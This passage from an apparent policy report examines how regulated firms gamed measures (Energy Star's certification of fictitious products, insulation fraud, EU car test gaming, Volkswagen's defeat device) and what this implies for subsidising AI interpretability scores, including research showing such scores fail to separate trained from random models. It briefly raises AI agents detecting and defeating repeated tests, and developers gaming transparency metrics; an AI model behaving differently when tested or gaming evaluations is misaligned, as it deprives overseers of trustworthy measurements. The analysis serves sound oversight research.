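Investigators can also test how easily companies could cheat by trying it themselves. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers and gave them websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the labels before they had any certified products.

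The investigators then applied for certification of 20 products that didn't exist, using invented figures that met the requirements. Certification had financial consequences. Federal agencies generally had to buy products with the Energy Star label or a similar federal designation, and states were about to distribute nearly $300 million in rebates for efficient appliances. Several of the fictitious products would also have qualified buyers for federal tax credits.

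Energy Star certified 15 of the 20 and rejected two. The other three were still undecided when the investigation ended. For 16 of the products, the programme relied entirely on the company's own claims.

| Did the rules require outside verification? | Products | Certified | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Yes | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system had processed the application, and officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description. A computer monitor was certified within 30 minutes. A dehumidifier with figures 20% better than any rival's prompted a question, but officials accepted an email from the fictitious company confirming them.

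Outside verification worked when officials contacted the outside body. They rejected a ventilating fan after learning that the designated laboratory had never tested it, and a light bulb because it lacked certification from an approved laboratory. But the application for a room air cleaner, which the company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it, left out the required safety file number. Officials asked about the missing number, the investigators replied only that the product met the standard, and officials certified it.

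The result doesn't mean that 75% of real Energy Star labels were false, because the investigators chose products partly to probe particular controls. They also tested only the application process. Officials said they had other safeguards, including tests of high-volume products already in shops and complaints from competitors. Such complaints led the Energy Department to investigate LG's refrigerators, for example, and it later ordered the company to remove the label from some of them. But checks on products in shops cannot catch a false claim until people have started buying the product.

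The application forms did include a warning that false statements are a crime. It cited the wrong part of the US legal code.

### Energy Star since the test

EPA was already planning stricter checks when the investigators briefed it. According to Houde, the agency moved towards independent testing and certification by outside organisations after the investigation. Some manufacturers then needed outside certification, while others could still submit a list of qualifying products. Manufacturers objected to the cost, and the argument over who should pay for the checks continued for years.

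After a campaign to end Energy Star, Congress gave EPA just over $33 million to run the programme, slightly more than in fiscal year 2024. Michigan Public (2026) reported in February that staff losses had still slowed the certification of new products. On March 3, 2026, EPA agreed to hand leadership of the programme to the Energy Department, and the agencies published a transition plan on August 28, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* page.

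*Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026) reported that some supporters are optimistic because the Energy Department has run a similar partnership with industry. The department also writes the test procedures that Energy Star uses, and it enforces the legal minimum standards. However, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *Does Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift in Trump Administration's Approach to Appliance Efficiency*, found little public evidence of enforcement in the 14 months before the department sued a manufacturer in March.

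ENERGY STAR's funding is also unsettled. ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins* describes a House committee's proposal to provide about $33 million for fiscal year 2027, with the money still going through EPA. A subsidy for AI transparency would face a similar risk if its checks depended on annual budgets, because companies could keep collecting payments after funding for the checks ended.

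### Paying for insulation by the calculated saving

Britain's Energy Company Obligation requires energy suppliers to achieve a set amount of savings on household bills by paying for insulation, heating and other improvements. Customers fund the scheme through their energy bills. By March 2025, the current phase, which began in 2022, and a smaller companion scheme had upgraded 304,500 homes at a cost of £4.2 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025).

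For each home, an assessor calculates an energy efficiency rating, a coordinator draws up and oversees the plan, and an installer does the work. The price the supplier pays depends on the predicted cut in annual energy bills, which comes from the assessment of the home rather than the household's later bills.

That gives everyone involved a reason to exaggerate. An assessor could, for example, record a house as less efficient than it was, so that the same insulation appeared to save more. The assessor and coordinator were meant to be a check on the installer, but installers often hired and paid them, and sometimes all three worked for the same business. Randomly assigned auditors would not depend on the installer for their next job.

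In April 2024 TrustMark, the not-for-profit company that oversees quality for the scheme, warned the government that some businesses seemed to be falsifying details of buildings to get larger payments. Ofgem, the energy regulator, later estimated that businesses had made false claims for 5,600 to 16,500 homes, worth £56 million to £165 million, or 1.3% to 3.9% of the cost of the two schemes. Official estimates of fraud and error in two other British heating subsidies in 2024–25 were 1% and 2%.

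The true level of fraud could be higher. The estimate covers claims TrustMark had identified as suspicious, and the National Audit Office also heard of claims for ineligible homes and households. Ofgem and the energy department did not have good enough data to estimate the total. The department told Ofgem to keep processing installations unless it had very clear evidence of fraud in more than 2% of them, a hard standard to meet without good data.

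### Poor work that wasn't necessarily fraud

The insulation was often bad, which is a separate problem from false claims. An installer can describe a house honestly and still botch the job, or exaggerate the saving from good work. The government doesn't know how often the two problems occurred together.

Between June and August 2025, auditors inspected a random sample of 758 homes with wall insulation that installers had completed before mid-January. Of the homes with external insulation, 98% had major faults. These included 92% with faults that would affect how well the insulation worked, often because rain could get in and cause mould, and 6% with immediate health or safety risks, such as inadequate ventilation for a gas boiler. Of the homes with internal insulation, 29% had major faults, including 2% with immediate risks.

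People worried about damp may have been more willing to let the auditors in. Of the 1,186 households they reached, 428 refused. But these refusals can't explain the result for external insulation. Even if all 428 had external insulation without major faults, the fault rate among the households reached would still have been about 46%.

Repairing these faults may cost more than the suspected fraud. TrustMark expects most repairs to cost £5,000 to £18,000 for external insulation and £250 to £6,000 for internal insulation, if installers make them before serious damage occurs. The total would be roughly £120 million to £480 million for the estimated 22,800 homes with faulty external insulation and 10,900 with faulty internal insulation. The installers are liable for this cost, but some may not pay it. Of the 194 businesses with outstanding repairs, 27 had left TrustMark's register by August 2025,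 and TrustMark warned that some directors might close their companies and start again. Clawbacks have the same weakness, because a government can't recover money from a company that no longer exists.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict poor work, since the payment depended on the calculated saving and not on whether the wall let in water. But the payment rule can't be the whole explanation, because installers of internal insulation worked under the same rule and had a much lower fault rate. The National Audit Office lists other possible causes, including unskilled subcontractors and confusion about which standards applied.

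Two government-funded schemes used the same quality system but gave grants to local authorities and housing associations. Only 12% of their external wall insulation and 10% of their internal wall insulation had major faults. Oversight by a government-appointed agent, which the Energy Company Obligation lacked, probably helped. The buildings and installers may also have differed, so the gap between 98% and 12% doesn't isolate the effect of paying by calculated saving.

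The National Audit Office says it is unclear how far the faults will reduce the energy savings, so the audit's 98% fault rate doesn't show what share of the measured savings was false. The government would need to know that share to set the right price.

### Why the warning came so late

TrustMark took over quality monitoring in July 2021, but it didn't warn the government about external wall insulation until October 2024. It was short of money and staff. Its main income was a £45 fee for each registered installation, so it had to build its systems before the fees came in. Installations under the main scheme rose from 88,505 in its first year to 308,889 in its third, and TrustMark's data analysis tools were not all working until late 2024. It also received more than 30 forms for each project, which made problems harder to spot.

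The certification bodies that approve installers had to inspect only 3% to 7% of each installer's external wall jobs. The share depended on the installer's record, so an installer could keep it low by switching to a new certification body or using several at once. Some installers may also have under-reported how many jobs they had done.

With so few inspections, careless work could be profitable. Repairing a job that fails inspection costs £5,000 to £18,000, and 3% to 7% of jobs are inspected. If having to make that repair is the only penalty, the expected penalty is £150 to £1,260 per bad job, so cutting corners is profitable whenever it saves more than that.

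The inspections that did take place were hard to interpret. The bodies involved had no common way of grading faults until March 2025, and their results still differed afterwards. The certification bodies' inspections found major faults in only about half of external wall jobs, possibly because they looked at individual measures rather than the whole house. Nobody had asked whether all the inspections together were enough to show that most of the work was sound.

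Responsibility for detecting fraud was also split among several organisations. Energy suppliers had little financial reason to look for it once they had paid for a job and counted it towards their target. TrustMark and the certification bodies had no official duty to look for fraud, and Ofgem relied on others to report it. The energy department had no representative on TrustMark's board and received no formal reports of inspection results. In 2022 the department had rated it "very unlikely" that TrustMark would fail to carry out its checks properly.

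A random audit would probably have revealed the problem much earlier, and would have been cheap. The department committed £1.5 million over two years to outside audit contracts, less than 0.04% of the £4.2 billion the schemes had cost. The £1.5 million excludes officials' time and the extra inspections by TrustMark and the certification bodies, but even several times that amount would be small compared with the cost of the schemes.

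### Running the same checks on AI

A bunching study would be difficult for AI. Houde had data on thousands of refrigerators, while only a few companies make the most capable AI models. With a few dozen scores, a cluster at the threshold could easily be a coincidence. The study would be more practical for a tax credit that thousands of businesses could claim for adopting interpretable systems, though it still couldn't show whether the systems had improved or only the paperwork had.

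Goeschl's approach needs fewer models, because it compares each developer's reported score with an independent result for the same model. But a suitable independent test would be hard to find, because there is no standard way to measure how well people understand a language model, as there is for a refrigerator's electricity use. If an independent test gave a lower score, the developer might have exaggerated, or the two tests might be measuring different things. The examiners would also need to test the same version the developer did, since a developer can change a model after submitting its score.

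A covert test would be easier. Investigators could apply for the subsidy with convincing explanations of a model that doesn't exist, or with explanations they know are wrong. A small fictitious company claiming a tax credit might fool reviewers, though a fictitious rival to OpenAI would not. If the application succeeded, the government would know that its reviewers weren't checking claims against a real model. It would not learn how many real applicants were cheating, and a reviewer who caught every fictitious company might still accept a poor explanation from a real one.

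Random audits of subsidized developers would need an agreed standard and access to the models. More than a third of the British households that auditors reached refused to let them in, and an AI developer with something to hide has a stronger reason to refuse. The government could make access a condition of the subsidy.

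## Car emissions: laboratory ratings against the road

Cars are easier to check than refrigerators or insulated walls, because drivers find out how much fuel they use every time they fill the tank. Europe has records of fuel use from before and after governments tied financial incentives to the official ratings. These records make it possible to estimate how much of a measured improvement was false, which was not possible with the insulation audits.

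### The old test and its liberties

Until 2017, Europe rated new cars with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on a treadmill for cars, with one programme for city driving and another for highways. Technicians captured the exhaust and calculated the car's fuel consumption from the gases in it. They also let the car coast to measure its air resistance. The CO2 rating is the fuel consumption converted to other units, with each extra litre of petrol per 100 km adding about 23 grams of CO2 per kilometre.

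Carmakers paid the outside laboratories that ran the tests, so the laboratories had little reason to be strict. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) explains that the rules also did not expressly bar a carmaker from submitting a modified car. Carmakers removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to be most efficient at the speeds used in the test. American rules were much more explicit about the car and the procedure.

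All this was test preparation rather than falsification. A car with taped doors really did use that little fuel on the treadmill.

For about a decade the ratings appeared on labels and in advertisements, but no European policy depended directly on fuel consumption. Then in 2007 the European Union (EU) announced a limit on the average CO2 rating of each carmaker's new cars. The limit became law in 2009, and enforcement began in 2012. No carmaker met the limit in 2007, and if none had changed its cars, the average fine would have been €1,250 per car. Between 2008 and 2010, France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands also began taxing cars according to the same ratings.

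### Fuel cards from 266,000 Dutch drivers

Reynaert and Sallee obtained records from a Dutch company that issues cards for buying fuel. At each visit to a filling station, the system recorded how many litres the driver bought, and the driver typed in the reading on the odometer. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers from 2004 to 2015. They divided the litres by the distance since the previous visit and compared the result with the car's official rating:

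performance gap = (consumption on the road − official consumption) / official consumption

For example, a car rated at 4 litres per 100 km that uses 6 on the road has a performance gap of 50%.

For models released between 1998 and 2006, the gap between official and on-road fuel consumption averaged 12% to 20%, with a slight upward trend after 2004. The gap then grew with every model year and reached almost 55% for 2014 models. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while on-road consumption fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the measured gains since the policy began were false.

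Whether an improvement is real depends on how much the gap grows, not on its size alone. Suppose a car rated at 6 litres uses 15% more on the road, or 6.9 litres, and its successor is rated at 4 litres. If the gap is still 15%, the new car uses 4.6 litres and the whole improvement is real. If the gap has grown to 50%, the new car uses 6 litres. The real saving is then 0.9 litres, compared with an official saving of 2 litres, so 55% of the measured gain is false.

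Most of the Dutch drivers had company cars, and their employers paid for the fuel. This may have made them drive less economically than other people, but it would explain a growing gap only if company drivers had changed over the period. When Reynaert and Sallee held the mix of models, driving conditions and annual distance constant, the gap still grew by about 41 percentage points between 1998 and 2014, or by about 34 when they also allowed for the age of the car. If the gap had grown because people drive more carelessly when their cars are cheaper to run, diesels, which are about 30% more efficient than petrol cars, should have had a larger and faster-growing gap, but they didn't.

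The evidence is weakest on whether the policy caused the gap to widen. The EU introduced the limit gradually and applied it to every carmaker, so there was no unaffected group to compare. The case rests mostly on timing. Under the same test, the gap had been fairly steady for years while the fuel ratings were used only in labels and advertisements, and it grew rapidly once fines and taxes also depended on them, as Goodhart's law would predict.

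The Dutch figures also let us roughly estimate the numbers missing from the earlier worked example. If 65% of a measured gain is false, and real and surface work don't compete for the same people, a unit of surface effort adds about 1.36 times as many points as a unit of real effort. The best price for a point is then 35% of what an honestly earned point is worth, and paying that full worth would do net harm. The 35% is based on data from a real industry, but it doesn't carry over to AI developers because the tricks available to them are different.

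### How buyers can gain from gaming

Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European car market suggest that car buyers benefit overall from false ratings, at least when the ratings also determine whether carmakers meet a strict limit.

Without an emissions limit, gaming harms buyers because they underestimate fuel costs, so they choose the wrong car and pay more for it. With a limit, gaming lowers prices instead. In the simulations, an honest carmaker meets the limit by selling a larger share of efficient models, so some customers end up with cars they like less. A carmaker that games the test doesn't have to push customers towards other models, which saves those customers more than they lose by misjudging fuel costs. Buyers gained overall even when they believed the ratings completely, and over a wide range of assumptions their loss from misjudgement was about a tenth of their gain from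 better prices.

The calculation covers only car buyers' private interests and leaves out the damage from the extra CO2, so it doesn't show that gaming is good for society. Using a price of $40 per ton of carbon, Reynaert and Sallee value the emission cuts that existed only on paper at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. Gaming the limit can make society better off only if the limit was too strict to begin with.

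Customers may not complain when a developer games its transparency score, because the subsidy it collects might lower the price they pay for its chatbot. Taxpayers would fund that subsidy, and anyone the model later harms would also bear the consequences. A government that relied on customers to report gaming might not learn of it for a long time.

Carmakers also put pressure on each other to game the test. In the simulations, the policy roughly tripled what a single carmaker gained from gaming if all the others stayed honest. The Dutch data are consistent with pressure across the whole industry. All ten of the brands with the most data had a much larger gap in 2010–2014 than in 1998–2006. If companies had gamed only a few models heavily, the differences between models should have widened, but they did not.

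### Volkswagen

Volkswagen went further and installed software in its diesel cars to cheat the laboratory test. The software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a treadmill, and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

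Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem in 2014 while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. They drove two Volkswagens and a BMW on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, expecting to show that diesels sold in America were clean. The Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It had already agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion there, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners.

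Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this, because the software would have detected the test again. The AI agents that DARPA warned about could defeat a repeated test in the same way, even if nobody at the AI company intended it.

Volkswagen's fraud concerned nitrogen oxides rather than CO2. In the Dutch fuel data, its ratings were far from on-road fuel use, but Renault, Toyota and Ford had the three largest gaps. A regulator looking only for fraud would have missed most of the false fuel savings, which came from practices the rules allowed.

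### A new test and a meter in every car

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the old test with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure, which imitates normal driving more closely. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) measured the effect in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, an ICCT study published in June, using records from a German website where drivers log their fuel. Under the old test, the gap between official and real-world emissions grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016. For cars registered in 2018, when both tests were in use, the gap was 30% against the old ratings but only about 8% against the new ones. The gap against the new ratings had risen to about 12% by 2023, although it seems to have levelled off in 2024.

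The carmakers' trade association, ACEA, had objected to earlier research based on the same website. In Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, it called the data "not fully representative". It said the only official source was the fuel meters the EU had required in new cars since 2021, and that these had not yet collected enough data to show a trend.

The meters record all the fuel a car has used and the distance it has travelled. Garages read them during repairs and maintenance, and since 2023 inspectors have also read them during regular roadworthiness tests, if the owner agrees. Some cars already send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly, and from November 29, 2026, newly approved models will have to. The manufacturers and national governments pass the data on. According to the European Environment Agency, the latest release covers 9.9 million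 cars and vans registered from 2021 to 2024.

Díaz and colleagues analysed official data from 7.8 million cars with meters and found a larger gap between laboratory ratings and road emissions than the website had shown. The gap was 18% to 19% for cars with petrol or diesel engines, including hybrids that can't be plugged in. One likely reason for the higher figure is that the website's users mostly own their cars, while companies own about 60% of new cars in Europe. The gap for plug-in hybrids was much larger.

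| Year of registration | Gap, petrol and diesel cars | Gap, plug-in hybrids | Share of plug-in hybrids with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% | 54% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% | 38% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% | 16% |

A gap of 401% means that the average plug-in hybrid emitted about five times as much CO2 as its official rating.

The newest figures are the least certain, because few new cars have been taken to a garage yet and expensive models are more likely to send their data wirelessly. Díaz and colleagues therefore weighted the results by the number of each model sold. Without the weighting, the 2023 gap for petrol and diesel cars would be between 22% and 23%.

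The average official rating of all new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, from 147 to 106 grams of CO2 per kilometre. Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15%, and that this smaller fall came from the growing share of battery-electric cars. Among cars with a combustion engine, official emissions fell by 16% and real ones by 1%. Battery-electric cars have no exhaust emissions in the laboratory or on the road, so carmakers had no gap between the two to exploit.

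These estimates probably overstate the shortfall. Díaz and colleagues estimated real emissions mainly from the German website for 2018 but from the meters for 2023, and the meters give gaps 5 to 7 percentage points higher for petrol and diesel cars. Raising the 2018 estimate by 6% to allow for this gives a fall in real emissions of about 20% overall and about 7% among cars with an engine. These falls are no longer negligible, but they are still well short of the official improvement.

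ICCT's *Coming back to reality* (2022) stresses that the data are reliable only if the meters are accurate. Manufacturers have to demonstrate this accuracy when a model is approved and in later production checks. So far they have had little reason to tamper with the meters, since no fine depends on the readings. If fines did depend on them, the meters would need the same protection as the laboratory test.

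### Plug-in hybrids and the utility factor

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine that takes over when the battery runs low. The laboratory can measure emissions in both modes, but not how often the owner will charge the car. The regulator has to assume a share of the distance that drivers will cover in battery mode, called the utility factor:

official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 in engine mode

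A plug-in hybrid's official emissions figure depends heavily on its utility factor, the assumed share of distance driven on the battery. The blogger LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*, gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on petrol. Its official figure is 40 grams per kilometre with a utility factor of 75%, and 120 with a factor of 25%.

The factor rises with the car's electric range, so a carmaker can improve a rating by fitting a bigger battery even if the owner never plugs the car in. An AI subsidy could have the same flaw if it rewarded developers for giving customers a tool that explains the model, on the assumption that customers will use it.

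A carmaker that exceeds its emissions limit pays €95 for each gram per kilometre over it, multiplied by the number of cars it sells. According to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, against 24 in official tests. T&E campaigns for clean transport, but the figures come from the EU's meter data. For a carmaker over its limit, the 121-gram difference avoids about €11,500 in fines for each plug-in hybrid. On the road, these cars emitted only 14% less than conventional ones.

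The EU reduced the assumed share of electric driving in 2025 and planned to reduce it again from November 29, 2026. One day before the second change, the European Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that the postponement would apply retroactively, and that EU members and the European Parliament can still object. The Commission is consulting national representatives on a technical committee, according to Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026). According to LeRaffl, the committee's vote is on December 8.

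The Commission says the delay will give carmakers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids and a reason to extend their electric range. It plans to update the factor regularly from 2030, using data from the road. T&E argues that carmakers can cope without a delay. Its October 2026 report *Still smoking* found that upgraded models with a longer range had offset three quarters of the increase in official emissions caused by the 2025 change.

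Both arguments depend heavily on range. A longer range automatically lowers a car's official emissions, but it lowers real emissions only if the owner charges the car. T&E attributes the widening gap largely to heavier, more powerful, longer-range cars whose electric motors are too weak for them. Its analysis of road data covers models from 2024, before the first correction, so it can't show whether the upgraded models are cleaner in use. The 80 km condition may also produce a cluster of cars with ranges just over 80 km, much as the Energy Star requirement produced a cluster of refrigerators that just met it.

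### Making carmakers pay for a growing gap

EU law also provides for a broader remedy that would include conventional cars. A 2019 regulation required the Commission to use the meter data to assess whether it could adjust each carmaker's official CO2 performance from 2030, to stop the gap from growing. The Commission had to publish a method by 2026, but it had not done so when Díaz and colleagues reported in June 2026, and no adjustment was in force.

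They recommend a version that would tighten a carmaker's future limits in proportion to any growth in its gap, and they think it could start in 2027. Suppose a carmaker has a limit of 90 grams and a gap of 18%. If it just meets the limit, its cars emit 106 grams on the road. If the gap grows to 24%, cars with the same official result emit almost 112 grams on the road. The regulator would have to cut the limit to about 86 grams to bring road emissions back to 106.

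This approach ignores any gap that existed at the start. That is fairer to carmakers, since any laboratory test will differ somewhat from ordinary driving, but it also lets them keep the benefit of past gaming. It would also make them partly responsible for their customers' behaviour. In Baker's terms, the measure would be less distorted but riskier, because a carmaker could lose money when its drivers start driving faster or charging their cars less often.

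But carmakers can influence some of that behaviour. They could fit stronger electric motors, make charging easier or market plug-in hybrids to people who have somewhere to charge them. At present, none of this changes the official rating.

### How much of the gap is gaming?

For petrol and diesel cars, the size of the gap in any one year is weak evidence about gaming. The Dutch gap was already at least 12% before the carbon rules, partly because errors in drivers' odometer readings push the average up. Driving conditions also affect the gap. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2023) followed a fixed group of cars and found that their emissions fell around 2020, probably because the government had lowered motorway speed limits. The gap for those cars would have shrunk even though neither the cars nor their ratings had changed.

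The gap also depends on the type of driver. Díaz and colleagues cite earlier research that found it was about 8 percentage points higher for company cars than for private ones. This may partly explain why the Dutch fuel-card data showed a gap of almost 55% at the end of the old test, while the German website's data showed 37%.

None of these factors easily explains why the gap grew so much after 2007. Drivers in both countries would have had to get steadily worse for years, and German drivers would then have had to improve abruptly when the EU changed the test. Most of the growth was therefore probably gaming, meaning that carmakers improved the official results without a matching improvement on the road. Some of it may have been unintentional. An engineer may believe in a device that saves fuel when the car is standing still, but it will still improve the rating more than fuel use on the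 road if the test includes more standing still than most journeys do.

The 18% to 19% gap under the new test is harder to break down by cause. Brand averages range from 9% for Toyota to 26% for Renault and Fiat. But the brands sell different kinds of cars to different kinds of drivers, and Toyota sells many hybrids, so the ranking doesn't show which brand games the test most. The gap grew by only about one percentage point in two years, and changes in the sample could have caused that.

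The main cause is clearer for plug-in hybrids. CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* reported the Commission's finding that owners charged them less often than the official formula assumed. A comparison in *New plug-in hybrids deviate even more from test cycle fuel consumption*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, supports this. Private drivers used about three times as much fuel as the official figure, and drivers of company cars about five times as much. An employee whose company pays for petrol but not for electricity at home has little reason to plug in.

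Carmakers can't fairly be blamed for every uncharged battery, and the regulator chose the formula. But the EU has published meter data since 2024, so carmakers know by now that these cars emit several times their official rating. A company that builds cars to suit a formula it knows to be wrong is gaming the measure, even if every figure it reports is true. T&E says ACEA has also lobbied to cancel the next correction to the formula, which would protect the ratings without any engineering.

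A gap between an AI developer's test results and its customers' experience would be just as ambiguous, since customers may use the model for harder tasks than those in the test. The government would learn more by measuring the gap before the subsidy starts and then following customers whose use of the model stays the same. If the gap widened for those customers too, harder tasks would not explain it.

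## Experiments on AI interpretability and reasoning measures

Researchers could tell how much of a car's rating was false because they had fuel records from the road. AI has no equivalent record, but researchers can build a model in which there is nothing to understand and apply the transparency measure to it. If that model scores high, a developer could earn a high score without real insight.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

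The best-studied measures of a model's internals are scores for a tool called a sparse autoencoder. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each list has 2,304 activations. A single activation usually has no clear meaning, probably because the model stores far more concepts than it has activations and spreads each concept over many of them.

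A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. Its first half, the encoder, turns the 2,304 activations into a much longer list, for example of 73,728 entries called features, and leaves nearly all of them at zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the few features that are switched on. Training reduces

loss = reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

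where λ sets how strongly the training discourages using many features at once. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features should mean. Researchers hope that each one will match a concept that the model uses, and early work did find features for things like legal terms and DNA sequences.

The simplest way to grade an autoencoder is to measure how well it rebuilds the activations. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. However, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely large autoencoder using one feature at a time could rebuild everything perfectly, yet people would learn nothing from it, much like a dictionary with a separate entry for every sentence ever written.

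Autoencoders of a realistic size have a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four designs of autoencoder on artificial activations, which they made by mixing 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four scored about 0.71 on reconstruction, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is bad for safety, since a model that deceives people may do so only rarely.

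The design matters a lot, though. When every feature was equally common, one design found 99.9% of them, while another found 3 of 3,200 and still scored about 0.67 on reconstruction.

### How one AI grades another's explanations

Good reconstruction doesn't tell anyone what a feature means. With tens of thousands of features, researchers can't describe them all by hand, so they have language models do it. Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure:

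1. Pick 200 features at random and collect, for each one, up to 15 passages of text that activate it most strongly.
2. Give the passages to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which writes a short description such as "math expressions".
3. Give the description to a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, along with 100 passages, half of which activate the feature.
4. Ask the second copy which passages activate the feature. Its accuracy is the score, so guessing would earn about 0.5.

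A subsidy might be based on this kind of score, because the test is cheap to run and produces a number for any model. But the test only covers when a feature switches on, not what the model does with the feature afterwards. A feature might respond reliably to the word "aspirin" and have no effect on the model's medical advice, and an accurate description of it would still get a perfect score.

### Similar scores from random weights

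Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested explanation scores against a randomised baseline, meaning the same measure applied to a model with random weights. They first released the paper in January 2025 as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* and later revised it under the more cautious title *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

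The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each size.

| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Left the model as it was |
| Fully re-randomised | Replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained ones |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained tables that turn tokens into numbers and back |
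| Untrained | Used the weights the model had before training began |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but replaced each token with fresh random numbers every time it appeared |

The researchers trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of the features and graded them. In the main test, it was given passages with some tokens highlighted and had to judge whether these were the tokens that activated the feature.

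On the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores for the trained version and the random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. **A random model has learned nothing, so a high explanation score can't by itself be evidence that anyone understands what a model has learned.**

This is probably because text has plenty of structure before any model processes it. For example, a random network still responds consistently to a rare word like "serendipitous". An autoencoder can pick out that response, and a language model can correctly describe it as "the word serendipitous". Heap and colleagues found that random networks can preserve this kind of structure in simple artificial examples, and perhaps strengthen it, but they don't claim to know which effect explains their main result.

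In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. An earlier experiment by other researchers on a single-layer model had also found a clear difference. The gap narrowed as models got bigger, and governments care most about the biggest models. Heap and colleagues also cite work in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones.

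Heap and colleagues also counted how many different tokens activated each feature, and this measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented ideas rather than particular words. In the random models, features mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens. So the trained models probably did contain more interesting features, but the explanation score did not reflect this.

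A developer paid for variety could raise it too. The noise control had consistently high variety because its features responded to nothing in particular.

A government could instead pay only for the part of a score that exceeds the randomised baseline, but it would have to specify the baseline exactly. On several measures, the re-randomised models scored closer to the trained model than the untrained model did, so a developer that could choose its own baseline would have a reason to choose the untrained weights.

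### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. If high scores come from learning the model's real features, an autoencoder that can't learn properly should score much lower.

In their mildest version, each feature's direction (the pattern of activations it stands for) started at random and could move only a limited distance during training. This version scored 0.87 for explanations, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. Another test measured whether changing a few features could edit a single fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others. The mildest version scored 0.73 on this test, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72.

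This autoencoder may have learned quite a lot despite the limit, so these results are less damning than they look. The limit let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough for a direction that starts out unrelated to a real feature to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 is a perfect match.

The stricter versions are more informative, and their results are mixed. When the directions were completely fixed at random, the reconstruction score was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained version, and the fact-editing score was about 0.6, compared with about 0.73. When the researchers fixed the encoder, so that chance determined which passages activated each feature, only about 30% of features had explanation scores above 0.7. But on a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept such as a person's profession, an autoencoder with completely random directions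 scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. With tens of thousands of features, one will usually match the concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the measures, not autoencoders in general. An autoencoder that clearly beat all these baselines would be better evidence of real features.

### Whether better scores help with practical tasks

A flawed score might still be useful if autoencoders that score higher also work better in practice. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test this. It grades autoencoders on eight measures, including some based on practical tasks, such as removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without removing its knowledge of other subjects, or stopping a classifier from using a person's gender to guess their profession.

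Across more than 200 trained autoencoders of seven designs, improvements on the usual measure, reconstruction with few active features, did not reliably carry over to the other measures. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was slightly worse than some rivals at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures. A subsidy based on reconstruction would have steered developers away from it.

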